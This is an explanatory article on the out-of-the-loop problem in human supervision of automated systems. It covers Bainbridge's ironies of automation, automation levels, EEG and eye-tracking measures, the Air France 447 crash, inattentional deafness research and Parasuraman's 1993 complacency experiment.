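# The out-of-the-loop phenomenon in automated systems and its neurophysiological correlates

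## What being out of the loop means and how it is measured

The out-of-the-loop (OOL) phenomenon occurs when a person supervising an automated system loses track of what it is doing and becomes less ready to intervene. Pilots using an autopilot, drivers of partly automated cars and power plant operators all watch a machine run a process and step in when it fails. People who only watch tend to notice a failure late, misread it or handle it badly. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, identify out-of-the-loop crews in several air accident reports, including the one on Air France Flight 447. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applied the term to programmers who review code written by AI agents. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly through behaviour. Some researchers now look for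 signs of it in brain activity and eye movements, partly in the hope of detecting it before a failure reveals it.

### Two kinds of loop

The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering. A driver keeping a car in its lane sees where the car is, decides on a correction, turns the wheel and sees the result, which starts the next round. Driving contains several such loops, one inside another. Steering and braking take milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. A machine can take over the innermost loop, steering and braking, and leave the others to the driver.

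When a car steers itself, the driver no longer picks up small clues through the wheel or tests, with each correction, how the car responds. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 US patent for automated aircraft control, in which Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace described a computer directing planes with the controller "left out of the loop". A few years later, the psychologists Wickens and Kessel found that people outside the manual loop were slower to detect a change in how a system responded to control, and recovered from it less well, than people who had stayed in the loop.

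"Loop" also has a second sense. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on news without expecting them to act. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish this information loop from the control loop, in which readings come in from sensors and commands go back to the machinery. They read Endsley and Kiris, whose 1995 experiment helped to formalise the OOL problem, as referring mainly to the information loop. Automation can cut either loop alone. An autopilot with good displays takes over control but keeps the pilot informed, while a system that filters what reaches the cockpit can leave a pilot poorly informed even when flying by hand.

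Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, uses a coffee maker to explain the supervisor's position. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, which does no harm. If the same person has to supervise the machine all night, ready to step in, they are on the loop and need to know the machine's current state, its next state and what might stop it getting there. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, regards this middle position as the hard one.

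For driving, Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers from three continents, proposed definitions based on physical control and monitoring. A driver in the loop has physical control of the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop monitors without having control. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, with or without control, so this includes someone texting while driving an ordinary car. The group treats these states as regions of a continuum. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at the road. The group limits the out-of-the-loop problem to systems whose makers expect supervision, which excludes a passenger asleep in a car that needs no supervisor.

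Wilson and colleagues observe that "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. This usage is looser than that of Barshi and the driving group, who include a duty to monitor. Someone who promises "a human on the loop" can therefore mean a supervisor who watches the system or only a person who can switch it off.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, is the classic account of why people perform worse when they only watch a system. Bainbridge noted that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

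Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. The timing this takes fades without practice, so an expert who has spent long enough monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Lost skill also matters more during a takeover, because something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

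Operators' knowledge also depends on practice, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to build a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do this and must decide with very little information about the current state of the process.

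Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, because laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, according to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), train drivers learn to respond to the devices that check whether they are awake, such as pedals they must keep operating, so automatically that they keep responding correctly after their vigilance and awareness have dropped.

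The operator also has to judge whether the computer is right, even though it was installed because it controls the plant better than a person can. The computer makes decisions faster and from more variables than a person can check in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the resulting readings look acceptable. The readings often do, even when a fault is developing, because a good controller compensates for the fault and keeps them normal until it can compensate no further.

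When an automated system seldom fails, its supervisor has little reason to keep monitoring it and gets little practice at taking over, so both tasks become harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge drew on other people's scattered findings and reported no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit is also easy to overstate. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes with a short break. When they answered, they were right about 90 per cent of the time, with no credible decline. But they had something to judge every 8 to 92 seconds, so the experiment did not test how well people monitor a display where nothing happens. The analysis also left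 out events that drew no answer, although declining vigilance should produce exactly such misses.

### What goes wrong in the supervisor

Researchers suspect that several dysfunctions are involved in the out-of-the-loop phenomenon. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a monitoring task. Complacency means checking a system less than its real chance of failure warrants. In mind wandering, a person's thoughts drift from the task, with or without their noticing. Skills fade in the way Bainbridge described. The sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects, may weaken when a machine acts instead. Researchers measure it by asking people directly or by inferring it from intentional binding, a change in the perceived time between an action and its effect.

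The remaining proposed explanation, loss of situation awareness, has the most developed theory. Endsley divides awareness into three levels, each dependent on the one before: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. Gouraud and colleagues cite an Eastern Airlines crew who were so occupied with a red light in the cockpit that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending, a failure at the first level. In the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong unit for their descent and came down far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display, so the pilots could see the number without understanding what it meant.

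Researchers disagree about which of these are causes and which are effects. Gouraud and colleagues attribute the OOL problem to complacency and a vigilance decrement in operators, whereas Merat and colleagues list complacent reliance and low awareness among the possible consequences of automation. In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) accept that vigilance, complacency and awareness all matter, but think the focus on these has obscured the more basic question of what distinguishes a supervisor who is in control from one who is merely present. They propose agency as the answer.

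The causal link between complacency and mind wandering could run in either direction. Complacency might free mental capacity that mind wandering then fills, or mind wandering might come first and lower the amount of confidence a person needs before becoming complacent. Gouraud and colleagues considered both possibilities and found too little data to choose between them. This is partly because long use of reliable automation tends to bring on all the factors at once, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the others constant.

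### How much the machine does

Much of the research varies the level of automation, meaning how much of the detecting, deciding and acting the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the best known, has ten levels, condensed here into six rows.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Chooses and acts |
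| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless it receives a veto within a set time | Can veto |
| 7–9 | Acts, then reports always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | Learns of the action afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

The scale covers only decisions and actions. Later researchers added a second dimension, the stage at which the machine helps: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision or carrying it out. Level and stage together make up the "degree of automation". In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree rises, workload falls and routine performance improves, but awareness and performance after a failure get worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

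Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured that fall in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 undergraduates manage simulated air traffic. For half, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant decided what to do. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. The automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. The second group took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, but caught about as many. Neither group worked without automation in the test sessions, so the study compares two degrees of automation and doesn't show how far either differs from manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether models of this type describe how operators of real, complex systems behave.

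Speed and accuracy after a failure are the most direct measures of the OOL phenomenon, but they are available only after the failure has happened. Questionnaires can be given earlier. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used two standard ones, in which supervisors rate their own awareness and workload. However, someone who has lost track without knowing it will not report it. Ratings can also be inconsistent predictors. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes to ask about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. In their earlier study, a rise in a person's trust was associated with slower takeovers. The new study did not reproduce this, and across both groups a rise in trust was associated with catching more of the missed conflicts.

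Sensors could measure a person's situation awareness without pausing the task or relying on people to judge their own awareness. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) examines a proposal that automated systems should monitor the person's awareness and adapt to it, just as the person monitors the systems.

### What brain and eye recordings pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. A single neuron's current is far too weak to register. According to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, the signal comes from tens of thousands of parallel neurons in the cortex that are active in step, so that their small currents add up. The skull and scalp then weaken and blur the signal, so EEG can locate brain activity only roughly, although it records the timing precisely.

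Part of the signal is rhythmic, and researchers measure the strength of each rhythm. Alpha activity, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, often rises as attention turns inward. Gouraud and colleagues review evidence that it is a sign of the brain damping down sensory input, including a study that found stronger alpha at the back of the head during mind wandering. Theta activity, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, rises over the front of the head when a task demands cognitive control. Neither rhythm is specific to supervision, and alpha also rises when people close their eyes.

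An event-related potential (ERP) is the average EEG response to a repeated event, such as a beep or a machine's error. Averaging is necessary because the response is much smaller than the background activity. Suppose a beep evokes a response of 1 unit while the background varies by about 10, so the response isn't visible in a single trial. Researchers cut out the EEG that follows each beep, align the segments to the beep and take the mean at every time point. The response remains in the average because it is roughly the same each time. The background is positive in some trials and negative in others, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. After 100 beeps it is down to 1 unit, as large as the response. After about 600, which FieldTrip's *Analysis of ERPs* gives as an example of an hour's recording, it is about 0.4.

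The most relevant wave here is the P3, a positive swing roughly 300 milliseconds or more after the event. Researchers link its size to how much attention a person gives the event. Interpreting it requires some caution, because *Explaining event-related fields by a mechanistic model* notes that the shape of such responses varies greatly between people and that scientists still don't understand well what they mean.

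Averaging works poorly for studying supervision because failures are rare. Averaging over six failures, the number each participant met in the air traffic experiment, would leave a background of about 4 units over a response of 1. Experimenters can instead play frequent beeps unrelated to the task and use the response to them as a gauge of spare attention. They can also make the machine fail far more often than a real one would, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting such a system, and without that trust they are no longer complacent. If a task has no discrete events, there is no moment on which to align the EEG segments for averaging. *Temporal Dynamics of EEG Reflect Continuous Error Correction during Force Control*, a study of people holding a steady force, therefore related the ongoing EEG to performance instead of using ERPs.

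Eye trackers use cameras, often with infrared light, to record fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, when they jump to the next. These recordings show where a supervisor looks, for how long and how widely, but not whether the supervisor understood what was there. Longer blinks and drooping eyelids tend to accompany sleepiness. The pupil responds mainly to light and less strongly to mental effort, so a change in screen brightness can hide the effect of mental effort.

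Ficarella and colleagues tried to use these measures to distinguish disengagement from lowered vigilance. Their volunteers watched four flight parameters and judged whether each significant change by the autopilot followed a rule. The researchers intended long waits between changes to produce disengagement, and time on the task to lower vigilance. People responded about a quarter of a second later after the longest waits than after the shortest, and before those late responses they made fewer saccades and fewer but longer fixations. As the session went on, fixations got shorter, while blinks became longer and more frequent. Eyelids also seemed to narrow, but people differed so much that this result did not hold up in a stricter analysis. The opposite changes in fixation length are decent evidence for two separate states, although calling the first one disengagement is an inference from the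 length of the wait.

### From a correlate to an alarm

A signal that changes with poor supervision is a correlate and may have nothing to do with its cause. Tiredness, for example, could raise alpha activity and slow a response without either affecting the other. Comparisons between conditions can also mislead. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* compared the EEG of people driving with that of people watching a replay. Any difference might reflect engagement, but drivers also move their arms and eyes more, and muscles and eyes produce voltages at the scalp. The researchers checked for this contamination but could not fully exclude effects of time on task or falling vigilance. The viewers also had nothing to take over, so the study provides little evidence about people supervising automation.

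A warning device can work without information about the cause if its predictions are accurate enough for one person at one moment. An effect found in averages over many trials and people may not be strong enough for that. Ficarella and colleagues trained a classifier for each participant to predict, using only eye data from the seconds before a change, whether the response would be fast or slow. Accuracy was reliably above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but it reached 56 per cent at best, even with responses close to the median left out to make classification easier.

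Suppose a supervisor is dangerously slow in 50 of every 1,000 moments, and a detector correctly classifies 56 per cent of both the slow and the normal moments. It will flag 28 slow moments and 418 normal ones, so about 6 in 100 alarms will be correct, compared with 5 in 100 if the alarms were random. Most supervisors would switch off a detector with so many false alarms. Timing is also an obstacle, because the classifier used data from the last six seconds before each event, whereas Bainbridge's operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour to get the feel of their plant.

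## Air France Flight 447, a crew that did not understand its aircraft's state

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice briefly blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched itself off, and two co-pilots lost control of an aircraft whose engines and control surfaces still worked. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years later. The main evidence is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which combined about 1,300 recorded flight parameters with two hours of cockpit audio.

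### The last four and a half minutes

The captain left the cockpit for his scheduled rest at about 2:02 (all times are UTC). The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying, which in cruise mostly meant supervising the autopilot. The second co-pilot, who had 6,547 hours, took the captain's seat. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet in the belt of storms near the equator. The co-pilots discussed the turbulence, warned the cabin crew about it and at 2:08 turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar.

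An aircraft's pitot probes are forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. Ice crystals probably built up inside Flight 447's probes faster than the heaters could clear them. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that the three speed measurements disagreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnected within seconds. The false speed also made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet.

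The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right. He moved the sidestick from stop to stop to level the wings, and also pulled the nose up. The BEA thinks the crew had noticed that the autopilot had disconnected but did not know why, and had not yet noticed the faulty speed readings. The pilot may have pulled up to regain the height that the display indicated he had lost.

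The aircraft now also responded differently to the stick. On an A330 the stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the wing from meeting the air at too steep an angle, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In a stall the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift drops, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Without reliable speeds the computers switched to alternate law, which replaces that protection with a warning. The warning, a voice calling "Stall, stall", sounded briefly twice, and the second co-pilot asked "What is that?"

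At 2:10:16, the second co-pilot said "We've lost the speeds" and began reading out messages from the screen that lists faults. They covered the loss of autothrust and the switch to alternate law, but none showed that the airspeeds disagreed. One gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made flying too fast look like the main danger. Neither pilot called for Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which starts with switching off the automatic systems and setting a fixed nose angle and engine power.

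Meanwhile the nose had risen to 11 degrees and the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. The second co-pilot noticed and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The second co-pilot turned his attention back to the fault and switched the right-hand display to another speed source. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

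The stall warning came on again at 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, and this time continued for 54 seconds. The airframe began to shake. The pilot flying set full power and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Neither pilot mentioned a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may have believed that he was going too fast.

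The captain returned at 2:11:42, as the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute, with the wing meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. At about the same time, the stall warning stopped, for a reason explained below, and the speeds disappeared from the displays. At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said "I have no more displays". The captain did not identify the stall either.

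The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots) and moving forward over the water at 107 knots. It was therefore descending at roughly 45 degrees, although its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon. A pilot looking only at the nose angle and engine power could have thought the aircraft was climbing.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect and cannot explain. Mode confusion is a common cause. Many systems respond to the same input differently depending on their mode, so a user who is wrong about the mode will predict the wrong response. The autopilot's disconnection clearly surprised this crew, who may also have been confused about two modes.

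The second co-pilot read the words "alternate law" aloud, but the BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have taken in what this change of control law implied. Pilots commonly believed that this type of aircraft could not stall, which is close to true in normal law. Anyone who still believed it would have had a reason to dismiss the stall warning as false.

The flight director draws two green bars on the main display to show the pilot where to point the nose. When the airspeed readings failed, the bars disappeared, but the system stayed switched on, so they came back automatically whenever two speed sources agreed. Before the failure, they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. From 2:10:47 they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, because the system had restarted in a mode that holds the aircraft's vertical speed at that moment. A small label showed the change, but nobody read it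 out. The pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars while the stall warning sounded, perhaps thinking they would take him back to his cruising level. Under the unreliable airspeed procedure, he would have switched the flight director off.

The two earlier accidents mentioned in the previous section unfolded differently. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were circling at 2,000 feet near Miami, trying to work out why a green landing-gear light had not come on. (It had burnt out. Gouraud and colleagues wrongly call it a red light.) Someone probably nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft had sunk 250 feet, but nobody remarked on it. The crew realised what was happening only seconds before the crash, which killed 101 people. This crew fits the out-of-the-loop description better than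 the crew of Flight 447, because they were relying on the autopilot to hold their altitude and did not know it had stopped doing so.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg crashed at Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation investigators found, though they could not prove it, was that the pilots wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered 33 while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. In that mode, 33 commands a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate needed for a 3.3-degree descent at approach speed. The autopilot seems to have followed the crew's input correctly.

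### How much being out of the loop explains

A lapse in monitoring before the failure explains very little about Flight 447. Only about a second passed between the first false speed reading and the autopilot's disconnection, so even an attentive crew could not have anticipated it. The co-pilots had been busy with the weather, and the BEA heard no sign of sleepiness on the recording. Neither a vigilance decrement nor complacency about the autopilot fits this evidence well, although the crew had never mentioned ice in the speed probes as a risk.

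The out-of-the-loop account fits the takeover better, because the co-pilots had to start flying by hand without a feel for how the aircraft was responding or how close it was to its limits. At that height and speed, the wing's normal angle to the air is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, and the cockpit did not display the wing's angle. The computers had also rejected the airspeed readings, and the fault screen listed only the consequences. This lack of information came from the design of the displays and would also have affected a crew who had been flying by hand all night.

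Startle is a strong rival explanation for the first few seconds. The BEA regards surprise as a normal reaction for any crew, and thinks that surprise, emotional strain and lack of practice together explain the abrupt first pull on the stick. Startle does not explain why the pilot kept pulling. The investigators offer several possible reasons, including his absorption in levelling the wings and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but do not choose between them.

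The sensor failure started the sequence but ended early. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby reading for 54 and the right-hand reading for at most 61. By about 2:11:07, with the aircraft still near its highest point, all three agreed on 185 knots, and they stayed usable for roughly half a minute before the stall disrupted them. But by then the pilots had good reason to distrust the readings.

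The stall warning also went silent too late to explain the loss of control. The warning depends on sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air. To prevent false alarms, the computers treat these sensors as unreliable when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots in this stall, so the warning stopped when the danger was greatest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. This could easily have taught him that pushing forward was wrong, and it made the captain's task much harder. But the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped, and the BEA doubts that the crew could have recovered after that.

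Training is the most convincing of the rival explanations. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off was to set full power and a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. The pilot flying set full power and held the nose at around 12 degrees, so he may have been applying that procedure from memory at the wrong altitude.

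The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and no crew appeared to have applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and crews in such events tended to find it surprising and not credible. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Flight 447's crew was therefore typical in failing to diagnose the fault but unusual in making a steep, sustained climb. Being out of the loop may have contributed to both, but it cannot have been enough to cause the crash, because the other crews had been supervising the same kind of automation before the same kind of failure. The comparison is imperfect because the BEA could study only the cases with usable data,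 and those events were fairly short.

Hindsight limits what can be learned from any accident. Someone who knows that the aircraft was stalled can pick out the stall warning from the other alerts, but the pilots did not have that knowledge. The recorders also did not capture where the pilots looked or everything the right-hand display showed, so their beliefs can only be inferred from what they said and did. The BEA tried to reduce the effect of hindsight by asking whether another crew would have responded in the same way. But people study this flight because it ended badly, and nobody can rerun it with a crew who had been flying by hand. The accident can show that a supervisor may lose all understanding of an aircraft within a minute, but not how often that happens or how much of it is due to automation.

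### The criminal case

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

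The appeal judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that they called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because earlier action on probe icing and pilot training could have prevented it. The risk was known, and Air France had begun replacing this model of probe. Its first aircraft received the new one on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The verdict settles legal fault, subject to the further appeal, but has little bearing on what the pilots perceived. The BEA's investigation was not meant to assign blame.

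### Do pilots' skills fade?

This crew had never learned to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice only partly applies to them. Long-haul flying also gave them little practice at lower altitudes. In the six months before the crash, the second co-pilot flew 204 hours and made nine landings. The BEA quoted an internal Air France safety review that found long-haul pilots' handling skills were sometimes poor.

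Simulator studies differ on how much manual skill pilots lose. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was on tended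 to do worse on these tasks.

The two results are compatible if precise handling declines a little and diagnosis declines more. Failing to recognise a faulty instrument is close to what happened on Flight 447. But neither study followed the same pilots over time, so neither measured a decline directly. Long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, and people whose minds wander may be worse at diagnosis to begin with.

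### Alarms that pilots do not hear

The co-pilots never mentioned the stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. They may have heard it and dismissed it, or they may have failed to notice it because their attention was elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. The cockpit was noisy enough to make inattentional deafness plausible. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of this warning.

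Frédéric Dehais, a researcher in Toulouse, and his colleagues have produced the effect in flight simulators. For *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), 28 non-airline pilots made two landings, each with an audible alert. In one landing the alert sounded while they were dealing with windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind, and 11 of them (39 per cent) failed to report the alert or react to it properly. All of them noticed it in the landing without windshear. Pilots who made that landing first were less likely to miss the alert during windshear, which suggests that some prior exposure helps.

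Dehais, Roy and Scannella (2019) added EEG in *Inattentional Deafness to Auditory Alarms*. Thirteen pilots flew an easy and a difficult scenario in a moving simulator while listening for occasional alarm tones among more frequent non-alarm tones. In the difficult scenario they missed 58 per cent of the alarms. Missed alarms evoked a smaller P3, a wave linked to attention, than detected alarms did. They also evoked a smaller N1, a negative wave that occurs about 100 milliseconds after a sound and reflects the brain's early processing of it. The pilots who missed the most alarms had tended, in a separate test, to favour what they saw over what they heard.

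Another study supports the P3 result but leaves the N1 result less certain. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, had people report rare tones during an aviation task. Under high mental load, participants missed more than 31 per cent of the tones, and the P3 shrank sharply while the N1 did not change. A normal N1 means that the brain has processed the sound and attention fails later, whereas a reduced N1 means that the loss starts earlier. The studies' N1 results could differ because the tasks differed, or because this study compared high with low load while the other compared missed with detected alarms.

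These experiments make it plausible that the crew missed the first, very short stall warnings, but they are weaker evidence that the crew missed the long one. Participants missed isolated tones, whereas the stall warning repeated for almost a minute, together with a cricket-like sound and a shaking airframe. The pilot flying also set full power just after it began, which suggests he noticed it. Crews in similar incidents usually noticed the warning but distrusted it, so he seems more likely to have disbelieved it than missed it. The second co-pilot is harder to judge because he was busy calling the captain and did nothing that looked like a response to a stall.

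An aircraft that could detect a missed alarm might repeat it in another form, such as a large visual sign. Dehais, Roy and Scannella trained a classifier to distinguish missed from detected alarms using the EEG after a single tone, and it was right 72 per cent of the time. Pilots would miss 58 out of 100 alarms in the difficult scenario. If the classifier is equally accurate for missed and detected alarms, it would flag 42 of those 58 and wrongly flag 12 that the pilot had heard. Nearly four in five flags would be correct, far better than for the eye-movement detector discussed in the previous section, mainly because the system has to check only when an alarm has just sounded and pilots in this scenario missed so many. If pilots missed far fewer alarms, false flags would outnumber correct ones.

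The classifier also cannot predict a lapse before the alarm sounds, and it would not have helped a pilot who heard the warning and rejected it. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, a 2016 study of air traffic control, described detection during real work as difficult because the brain's response to a single sound is very small relative to background activity. Pilots would also have to accept wearing electrodes. *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness* therefore tested two more comfortable systems during simulated landings, including a strip of ten electrodes worn around the ear.

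## The 1993 complacency experiment on monitoring reliable automation

The crew of Flight 401 relied on an autopilot that was no longer holding their altitude. By 1976 the coding manual for NASA's incident-reporting scheme had a category for such cases called complacency, defined roughly as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that the system is in order. An analyst who applies this label after an incident already knows that the assumption was wrong, and can only guess whether the crew was self-satisfied. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and his colleagues looked for the effect in the laboratory. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), they described their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency makes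 people perform worse.

### Three tasks at once

The paper covers two experiments with a total of 40 participants. An earlier account by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the first experiment's method in detail. In that experiment, 24 non-pilots aged 19 to 43 used a simple flight simulation with three windows on one screen. In the tracking window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In the fuel window, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped for a minute. The monitoring window had four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers wobbled around the middle of the scale. Occasionally a pointer began to wobble around a different point, which counted as a malfunction.

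Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a program monitored the gauges. When the program detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the fault from the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After ten seconds the gauge reset itself, whether or not the participant had noticed the fault.

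Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The groups differed in how many of them the program caught and in whether that number changed from block to block.

| Automation | Caught by the program, per block | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

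Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. They then completed four 30-minute sessions of three blocks each. The experimenters told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the program off to simulate a total failure.

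People who monitored by hand while doing the other two tasks detected over 70 per cent of malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues. With variable-reliability automation, after the fourth block people caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions the automation missed. With constant-reliability automation, detection stayed low. The two automation groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes but did in all eleven later blocks, and according to the 1993 paper, the effect began at about 20 minutes. After the automation stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the variable-reliability group.

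Tracking and fuel management were equally good in both groups, so the variable-reliability group's better detection did not come from neglecting its other tasks. Response times did not differ either, which rules out a trade of speed for accuracy. The program caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions per block in both groups, so neither group had more failures to practise on.

The researchers had predicted this result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. Automation whose reliability keeps changing should prevent the view from becoming fixed.

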